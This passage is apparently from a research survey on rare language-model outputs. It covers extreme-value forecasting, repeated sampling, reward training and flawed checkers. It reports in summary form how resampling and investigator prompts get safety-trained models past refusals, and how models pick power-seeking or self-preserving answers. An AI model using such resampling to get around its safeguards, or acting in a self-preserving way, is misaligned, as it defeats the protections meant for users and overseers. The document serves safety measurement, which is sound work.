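TinyStories-8M is a pure imitator trained on stories written by another language model. This makes it convenient for finding tail errors, because one could apply the same method to the demonstrator and compare how often each model produces a given output. This comparison isn't possible with human demonstrators, because a person can't write a billion children's stories. Even an exact estimate of how often an imitator writes something therefore wouldn't show how often people do.

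### Forecasting from a small test

A developer may be able to test a thousand queries before release and then receive millions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) forecasts how bad the worst of those millions will be. It starts from each query's elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled answer shows a specified behavior. These probabilities are much more informative than a list of passes and failures, because a query with an elicitation probability of 1% can still pass a test that samples it once.

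The forecast relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in a sample. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability $p$ into a score, $-\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises with $p$. For a wide class of distributions, the logarithm of the fraction of queries above a given score is close to a straight line once the score is high enough. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to queries too rare to have appeared there. If $Q(m)$ is the elicitation probability that only one query in $m$ exceeds, the line implies

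$$-\ln Q(m) = A\,m^{-k},$$

where the constants $A$ and $k$ come from the fit.

Suppose the fitted line gives an elicitation probability of 0.1% for the top query in a hundred and 1% for the top query in a thousand. Then $-\ln Q$ falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6, and each further tenfold increase in queries lowers it by a third of its current value. The last column of the table shows how often best-of-10 could return the behavior for that top query.

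| Queries | Elicitation probability of the top query | Highest possible rate with best-of-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 4.6% (forecast) | 38% |
| 100,000 | 13% (forecast) | 75% |

A developer who tested a thousand queries would have found none that produced the behavior more than about 1% of the time. Among 100,000 queries, one is forecast to produce it 13% of the time without selection among samples.

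Jones and colleagues tried this on model-generated requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base model of each. They used between 100 and 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000.

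Some of the extreme-value method's forecasts missed by much more, and its average error over all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Forecasts that treated all the scores as normally distributed had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. They were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which can be computed directly from the model's own probabilities. Many other sentences would be just as harmful, so in a smaller test the researchers sampled at least 100 answers per request from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a telltale word. The average error in that test was only a factor of about 1.5.

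They also forecast how often a developer's instructions, such as to act as a health assistant, would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. The average error was five percentage points. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead trains agents so that their worst-case risk is easier to forecast.

Risk can also build up across many queries, even if no single query is likely to produce the behavior. If 100,000 queries each have a one in 100,000 chance of producing it, the chance that it appears at least once is 63%. Choosing the best of 100 samples for each query could raise this to nearly 100%.

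Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on a simulated "deployment", a larger set of queries from the same generator, up to about a thousand times the size of the test set. They did not check any forecast against real use. Angell and colleagues' check on unseen requests was also a simulation. Real users change what they ask, especially if they are trying to get around a refusal, and Jones and colleagues leave such changes to later work. According to Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, OpenAI estimates how often behaviors occur in conversations that resemble real use, but its method also loses precision when the behavior is rare enough.

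### Searching for prompts that bring out odd behavior

Eshra and colleagues look for outputs that are closer to inhuman: answers that run on far too long or repeat themselves endlessly. They measure repetition by the fractions $D_2$, $D_3$ and $D_4$ of two-, three- and four-token sequences in an answer that are distinct, and score the answer as

$$1 - D_2\,D_3\,D_4.$$

An answer that never repeats a pair of tokens scores 0. An answer made up of one ten-token phrase repeated a hundred times scores about 0.999999. A person could type that, but hardly anyone would answer a question that way.

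The RareTrap method applies splitting to prompts. It turns a random point in an abstract space into a short prompt, using another model's numerical representations of tokens, and records how long or repetitive the tested model's answer is. It then keeps the points with the most extreme answers, moves them slightly and tests the new points. If it keeps the top 10% in each of three rounds and 30% of the final batch pass the threshold, the estimated probability is $0.1^3 \times 0.3$, or 0.03%. The method needs as few as 200 answers and no access to the model's internals.

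The researchers found extreme answers from every model they tested, including ten open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They also tested two commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only for excessive length. The estimated probabilities depended heavily on how the researchers generated the prompts, and they warn against treating these estimates as rates in real use. The models always gave their most probable answer, so the results also don't show how often the same prompt would lead to a normal answer.

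Other searches look for prompts that bring out a behavior, without estimating its probability. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, trained "investigator" models to write prompts that bring out a given behavior in another model. These prompts succeeded for every request in a subset of AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, and got the target model to state falsehoods 85% of the time. They also brought out various "aberrant behaviors".

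Finding a prompt that elicits an output shows that the model can produce it, but gives little evidence of how often best-of-n would select it on ordinary prompts. A behavior that occurs 85% of the time after an investigator's prompt might have a probability of one in a trillion after a customer's usual complaint, and best-of-1,000 would then return it at most once in a billion decisions. Jones and colleagues warn that a search can find behavior too rare ever to occur in practice, and can also miss behavior that would occur. Wu and Hilton point out that a search can serve as importance sampling if one can calculate how likely each prompt was before the search, but nobody knows these probabilities for prompts from real users.

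When a system selects at every step, prompts and answers are no longer separate, because each selected answer becomes part of the next prompt. In the silent-teacher experiment, a few empty messages were enough to make further empty messages likely. Similarly, a selector that favored strange openings could, over several steps, create a context in which the model often behaves in inhuman ways.

### What the studies have counted

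The table compares the studies by what they vary, what they count and what kind of model they test.

| Study | What varies | Rare output | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton | Prompt | An arbitrary token, neither harmful nor inhuman | Small pure imitators |
| Parulekar and Liu | Prompt | The same | The same |
| Angell and colleagues | Answer, then prompt | Harmful help, flattery and made-up facts: unwanted | Instruction-tuned models |
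| Dorman and colleagues | Answer | Hard-to-read stories: unusual, but a person could write them | A pure imitator of machine-written stories |
| Jones and colleagues | Prompt and answer | Dangerous instructions and power-seeking choices: unwanted | Assistants, and two base models for some tests |
| Eshra and colleagues | Prompt | Overlong or repetitive text: close to inhuman | Open-weight and commercial models |
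| Li and colleagues | Prompt | Mostly harmful help and falsehoods: unwanted | Models that normally refuse harmful requests |

None of these papers estimates how often a pure imitator of people gives an inhuman answer to an ordinary prompt, and the argument about selection depends on that rate. Most of the unwanted outputs they study are things people write. Many people have published dangerous instructions, for example, and an imitator that never reproduced them would be a less accurate copy. Further training also changes the rates, so we can infer little about a base model from how often the assistant built from it gives harmful answers.

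Dorman and colleagues' method could come closest if it used the selector's score instead of the readability formula. Best-of-1,000,000 mostly returns answers from the top millionth of the selector's ranking. Ordinary sampling produces one such answer per million drafts, while tilted sampling could produce hundreds of them with much less computation. People could then read these answers and see what fraction were inhuman or harmful, without guessing the kind of error in advance.

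The procedure might still keep sampling variations on the first high-scoring answer it found and miss worse ones elsewhere. Dorman and colleagues also warn that this kind of sampling can require too much computation to be practical for large models, so they demonstrated it on one with eight million parameters.

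## What repeated sampling turns up

Several studies have given a model the same prompt up to 10,000 times and recorded whether any answer was a hit, such as a correct solution or a harmful reply. If each answer has probability $p$ of being a hit, the chance of at least one hit in $k$ tries is $1-(1-p)^k$. Best-of-$k$ can't return a hit more often than that, so these studies measure its upper limit for real models.

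### One prompt and many prompts

For a single prompt, the chance that every try fails shrinks exponentially, because each further try multiplies it by $1-p$. If $p$ is 1%, that chance is 90% after ten tries, 37% after 100, and 0.004% after 1,000.

The chance that all $k$ samples fail falls much more slowly when averaged over many prompts than it does on a single prompt. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, examined data on 128 math problems and 159 harmful requests. This chance fell exponentially with $k$ on each problem or request, but the average usually followed a power law, meaning it was proportional to $k$ raised to a fixed negative power.

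The reason is that prompts differ in difficulty. Suppose the hit probability varies from prompt to prompt according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1 with density

$$f(p) = \frac{p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}}{B(\alpha,\beta)}.$$

The Beta function $B(\alpha,\beta)$ is the constant that makes the total probability 1. A smaller $\alpha$ puts more of the prompts near zero. The average failure rate after $k$ tries is then

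$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^k f(p)\,dp = \frac{B(\alpha,\beta+k)}{B(\alpha,\beta)} = \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\cdot\frac{\Gamma(\beta+k)}{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+k)} \approx \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,k^{-\alpha}.$$

Multiplying the density by $(1-p)^k$ only raises the exponent of $1-p$, so the integral is another Beta function. The next step rewrites both Beta functions in terms of the gamma function $\Gamma$, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. The last step holds for large $k$.

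If $\alpha$ is 0.3, ten times as many tries multiply the failure rate by $10^{-0.3}$, or almost exactly one half. The table uses $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\beta = 1$, so the average chance of a hit on one try is 23%. For comparison, the middle column shows what would happen if every prompt had this same 23% chance.

| Tries per prompt | Failures if all prompts are equally hard | Failures if difficulty varies |
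|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 44.1% |
| 100 | practically none | 22.5% |
| 1,000 | practically none | 11.3% |
| 10,000 | practically none | 5.7% |

In this example, the share of prompts with a hit probability below $p$ is $p^{0.3}$. About 12.6% of prompts have a hit probability below 0.001, and half as many have a hit probability below 0.0001. After $k$ tries, the prompts still without a hit are mostly those with probabilities below about $1/k$, so each tenfold increase in tries roughly halves their number. Cutting their number to a tenth takes about 2,150 times as many tries.

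Schaeffer and colleagues prove, under mild conditions, that the average failure rate falls as a power law in the number of tries, with exponent $b$, exactly when the density of prompts with single-try success rate $p$ is proportional to $p^{b-1}$ near zero. For seven Pythia models on the math problems, the fitted exponents ranged from 0.19 to 0.37. They fitted the negative logarithm of the average success rate, which nearly equals the failure rate when failures are few. With an exponent of 0.3, ten times as many tries roughly halves this logarithm, which means taking the square root of the success rate. A success rate of 1% would therefore rise to 10%, then to 32%, 56%, 75% and 87% with each further tenfold increase in tries.

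Failure rates don't always follow a power law as the number of tries grows. One safety-trained model gave a harmful answer to every request within the number of tries allowed. None of the requests was nearly hopeless, so the average rate of failure to get a harmful answer fell faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that benchmarks produce power laws partly because people design them with a wide spread of difficulty. A shop's ordinary mail might have a different spread.

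They also found that the spread helps with prediction, as it does in extreme-value forecasts. Fitting a distribution to the hit probabilities of individual prompts, then simulating more tries, gave about a tenth of the relative error of fitting a line to the average curve. They measured this on synthetic data, where they knew the true exponent.

### Rare solutions worth finding

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, showed how useful rare samples can be. They drew up to 10,000 samples per problem on math and programming tasks, and up to 250 on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs. The table shows how often at least one sample was correct.

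| Task | Model | One sample | Many samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software bugs (SWE-bench Lite) | DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 15.9% | 56% (250 samples) |
| Programming contests | Gemma-2B | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 samples) |
| Competition math | Pythia-160M | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 samples) |

By making more attempts, a weaker model overtook the best system at the time, which fixed 43% of the software bugs in one attempt. Repeated attempts could also be cheaper. Five attempts per bug with the DeepSeek model fixed 29.6% of the bugs for about $11 in all, while one attempt per bug with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 26.7% for $51.

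To estimate success with $k$ tries, Brown and colleagues drew a larger number of samples, $N$, and counted the correct ones, $C$. The chance that $k$ of these samples, chosen at random, include a correct one is

$$1-\binom{N-C}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k}.$$

If three of 10,000 samples are correct, for example, a random 1,000 of them include a correct one about 27% of the time.

Some correct answers on math problems may be lucky guesses, because the researchers checked only the final answer. Pythia-160M is a tiny model, and if the answer is a small whole number, 10,000 guesses will often include it. To check the reasoning behind correct answers, Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions to grade-school problems by a much better model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The reasoning was sound in 96 of them. On problems that the model got right at most 10% of the time, it was sound in 11 of 15, and three of the other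 four were for a problem whose official answer was wrong. For that model and those problems, most of the rare correct answers came from ordinary reasoning that a person could follow.

Repeated sampling didn't help on some tasks. All eight Pythia models failed every programming problem, even with 10,000 samples each. This result doesn't show whether a correct program has a probability of one in a million or is so improbable that nobody will ever sample it.

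Repeated sampling can also produce a correct answer that the selection method fails to pick. On competition math, the share of problems for which Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced a correct answer rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.4% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues then tried to pick the right answer by majority vote, by a reward model's score, and by a vote weighted with those scores. Over the same range, the largest improvement from any of these methods was from 40.5% to 41.4% of problems answered correctly. A majority vote can't pick an answer that appears in one sample in a thousand, and the reward model evidently gave many wrong answers higher scores than the right ones.

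This gap hurts performance on mathematics but also limits the danger from tail errors. A rare harmful output is just as hard to select as a rare correct one, unless the selector favors it. A curve showing how often repeated sampling produces at least one harmful output may therefore greatly overstate how often a particular selector returns one.

### Whether reward training finds anything new

Researchers also use repeated sampling to test what reinforcement learning does to a model. Developers often train language models on math and programming problems by rewarding answers that pass an automatic check. This training could teach a model new ways to solve problems, or it could just increase how often the model produces solutions that it rarely produced before.

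*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) argues for the second view. It compares reward-trained models with the same models before that training, called base models, on math, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one or a few tries at a problem, but the base models solved more when each had many. The base models also produced the lines of reasoning that the trained models used.

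A made-up example shows how both results can hold. Half of the problems are easy and half are hard. The base model solves each easy problem 30% of the time and each hard problem 1% of the time. Training raises the success rate to 90% on the easy problems and to 5% on half of the hard ones. On the remaining hard problems, the rate falls to zero because the model no longer samples the unusual approaches they require.

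| Tries per problem | Base model solves | Trained model solves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.5% | 46.3% |
| 10 | 53% | 60% |
| 100 | 82% | 75% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 75% |

The trained model is much better for anyone who wants a single answer, but it has lost some of the base model's variety.

Training can't go "beyond the base model" in the sense of producing strings the base model never could, because the base model already gives every finite string of tokens some probability. But training could make the model produce solutions that people could never find in practice by sampling from the base model. If training doubled the probability of every token in a 1,000-token solution, the whole solution would become about $10^{301}$ times as likely. Best-of-n would need about that many samples to have the same effect.

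Training can only reward a solution that the model has already produced, which is one reason to doubt that it finds much that is new. Starting with easier problems might get around this by teaching steps that the model then combines on harder ones, so that solutions it would practically never have produced become common enough to reward. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that training on a curriculum, a planned sequence of problems, can take a model beyond its base model, so whether training can do this was still in dispute in 2026.

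If the 2025 result is right, reward training, like selection, mostly makes parts of an existing repertoire more common. This would be mildly reassuring about human-likeness, because the behavior would still come from an imitator, but the imitator's repertoire also includes its tail errors. According to the same paper, distillation, in which a model learns from another model's outputs, can add reasoning patterns that the base model lacked. The demonstrator is then a machine, so even a perfect imitation of it need not resemble a person.

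### What an imperfect checker lets through

All these success rates depend on the program or answer key that decides what counts as correct. If it sometimes accepts wrong answers, drawing more samples produces more wrong answers that are counted as correct.

Suppose a model attempts 100 programming problems. On each try, it has a 30% chance of solving each of the 50 easy problems, a 0.1% chance of solving each of the 30 hard ones, and no chance of solving the other 20. On every problem, it also has a 0.1% chance per try of writing a wrong program that passes the tests. The system submits the first program that passes.

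| Tries per problem | Problems that appear solved | Problems actually solved | Wrong programs among those submitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.1 | 15.0 | 0.7% |
| 100 | 57.3 | 52.6 | 8.4% |
| 1,000 | 88.6 | 62.8 | 29% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 64.8 | 35% |

On any one problem, the number of tries doesn't affect the chance that a submitted program is wrong. On a hard problem, that chance is one in two. But the system soon solves the easy problems, so most later successes are on problems where a false success is at least as likely as a real one. With 10,000 tries, the score is perfect, but more than a third of the submitted programs are wrong.

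Brown and colleagues found similar faults in real checkers. For 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems, the tests gave inconsistent results when run repeatedly on the same program. Two of the problems involved collections of items with no fixed order. The reference solutions sorted the items, but some of the model's programs didn't, so they passed only when the items happened to be in the expected order. If a flawed program had a 1% chance of passing, 250 such attempts would have a 92% chance of including at least one pass. In this case, the faults didn't account for the improvement, since the results were similar without the problems that had unreliable tests.

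Checkers can also reject correct work. In the programming contest data, 35 of 122 problems had official solutions that failed the problem's tests. Some problems allow several correct outputs, but the tests accept only one. Drawing many samples and keeping those that pass then selects for correct programs that also happen to match the quirks of the tests.

Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave the wrong official answer to the grade-school problem at least three times in 10,000 samples, so a selector that used the answer key would have returned it. The larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct never gave that answer in 10,000 samples, so it scored lower on this problem despite being the better model.

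Some checkers are far more reliable, such as Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal mathematical proof. But even a perfect proof checker tests only whether a proof is valid. Most work has no such checker, including letters to customers, where a single bad letter accepted by mistake might promise someone free lamps.

### Asking a safety-trained model again

Developers train assistants to refuse harmful requests, which makes harmful answers rare but usually doesn't eliminate them. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that if each answer to a request has a 1% chance of being harmful, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 392 answers will be harmful.

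Chouldechova and colleagues chose 392 because an earlier study had effectively counted one attack as successful if any of 392 answers was harmful, and compared it with an attack that got only one answer per request. They liken this to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another.

In their own tests of two Llama 2 chat models, about 20% of single answers counted as harmful under most of the sampling settings they tried. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer among 49 varied much more, so the average for single answers can be a poor guide to it. Under some settings, more of the requests had a small chance of a harmful answer instead of almost none, which made at least one harmful answer in 49 tries more likely.

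The judge's mistakes add up in the same way. Suppose a judge recognizes a fraction $t$ of harmful answers and wrongly flags a fraction $f$ of harmless ones. If a fraction $a$ of answers is really harmful, the measured rate for single answers is on average

$$t\,a + f\,(1-a).$$

For a model that never gives a harmful answer, this is $f$. If $f$ is 1% and the judge's mistakes are independent, the judge has a 98% chance of flagging at least one of 392 answers. A perfectly safe model would then look almost as bad as one that gives a harmful answer on 1% of tries. To tell them apart, someone has to read the flagged answers.

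*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports how much the judge affected the results when the researchers sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B-Chat, a small safety-trained model. They collected 100 answers to each request without changing its wording. The table shows the share of requests that counted as successes.

| What counted as a success | One answer | 100 answers |
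|---|---|---|
| No standard refusal phrase | 0% | 100% |
| A trained classifier rated the answer risky | 0% | 80% |
| Another language model judged the answer specific and convincing | 0% | 50% |
| Informal reading by one of the researchers | – | about 42% |

The first method checked only for phrases that models use to refuse. Some of the answers it counted as successes were incoherent text that contained words from the request. The difference was even larger elsewhere in the study, where one attack had an average success rate of 96% by the first method and 2.7% according to the language model judge.

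By the two stricter standards, repeated sampling found a harmful answer to nearly half of the requests, even though none of the single answers had counted as a success. These results are compatible. If every request had the same chance of a harmful answer, getting at least one in 100 answers for half of the requests would imply a chance of about 0.7% per answer. A test with one answer to each of 50 requests would then find no harmful answers 71% of the time.

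The researchers ran the experiment once, on one small model, and nobody independently checked the language model judge's accuracy in this setting. Nguyen and colleagues do not determine whether the extra successes are harmful behavior that training had suppressed or a product of sampling itself, such as incoherent answers that the judge wrongly counts as successes. They think suppression probably accounts for a good part of the extra successes.

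Attacks that use repeated attempts follow a similar pattern. Curves that Schaeffer and colleagues fitted for six commercial models imply that attacks succeed on 0.2% to 7% of harmful requests with one attempt and on 55% to 96% with 10,000.

### Suppressed outputs and inhuman outputs

These results establish that selection can reach outputs that training has made rare, but those outputs aren't necessarily inhuman. Some people write most kinds of harmful text, and an imitator learns to write it from them before safety training makes it less likely. When repeated sampling brings such text back, it may be closer to what the demonstrators would have done than the model's usual refusal is.

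Suppose the shop's clerks reply rudely to 5% of abusive messages, and an exact imitator does the same. The shop then trains the imitator to be polite, which reduces the rate to 0.05%. If a selector always preferred rude replies, best-of-100 sampling would produce a rude reply to 4.9% of abusive messages. That is almost a hundred times the trained model's rate, but about the same as the clerks' rate.

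With 10,000 drafts, the shop would send a rude reply 99% of the time, and no group of clerks is that rude. Strong selection can therefore make a suppressed behavior much more common than it is among people, even though a person could have written each reply. A behavior also isn't safe just because it came from humans. Instructions for a weapon are just as dangerous if the model learned them from a person.

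Tail errors differ from behavior suppressed by safety training because they have no human rate to return to. The imitator learned the suppressed behavior from many examples, so it probably retains some ability to produce it. It never learned its tail errors from examples, and their probabilities could be almost anything. The formula for the probability of at least one hit applies to both kinds of output, but a success curve for one can't be used to estimate $p$ for the other.

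The incoherent answers in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment are the closest thing to tail errors in these studies. A check for missing refusal phrases selected them from 100 samples, which supports the worry that a crude selector will choose text no person would write. But the researchers didn't count the incoherent answers, and the model had been through safety training, so the incoherence may not come from its imitation of people.

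Brown and colleagues' Pythia experiments avoid that last problem, because those models learned only to predict text. For each model, the researchers drew 10,000 answers to each of 128 competition math problems and counted the correct ones. Their data are public, so somebody could have a reward model choose the best of the 10,000 answers to each problem, then read the 128 chosen answers to see how many a person might have written.
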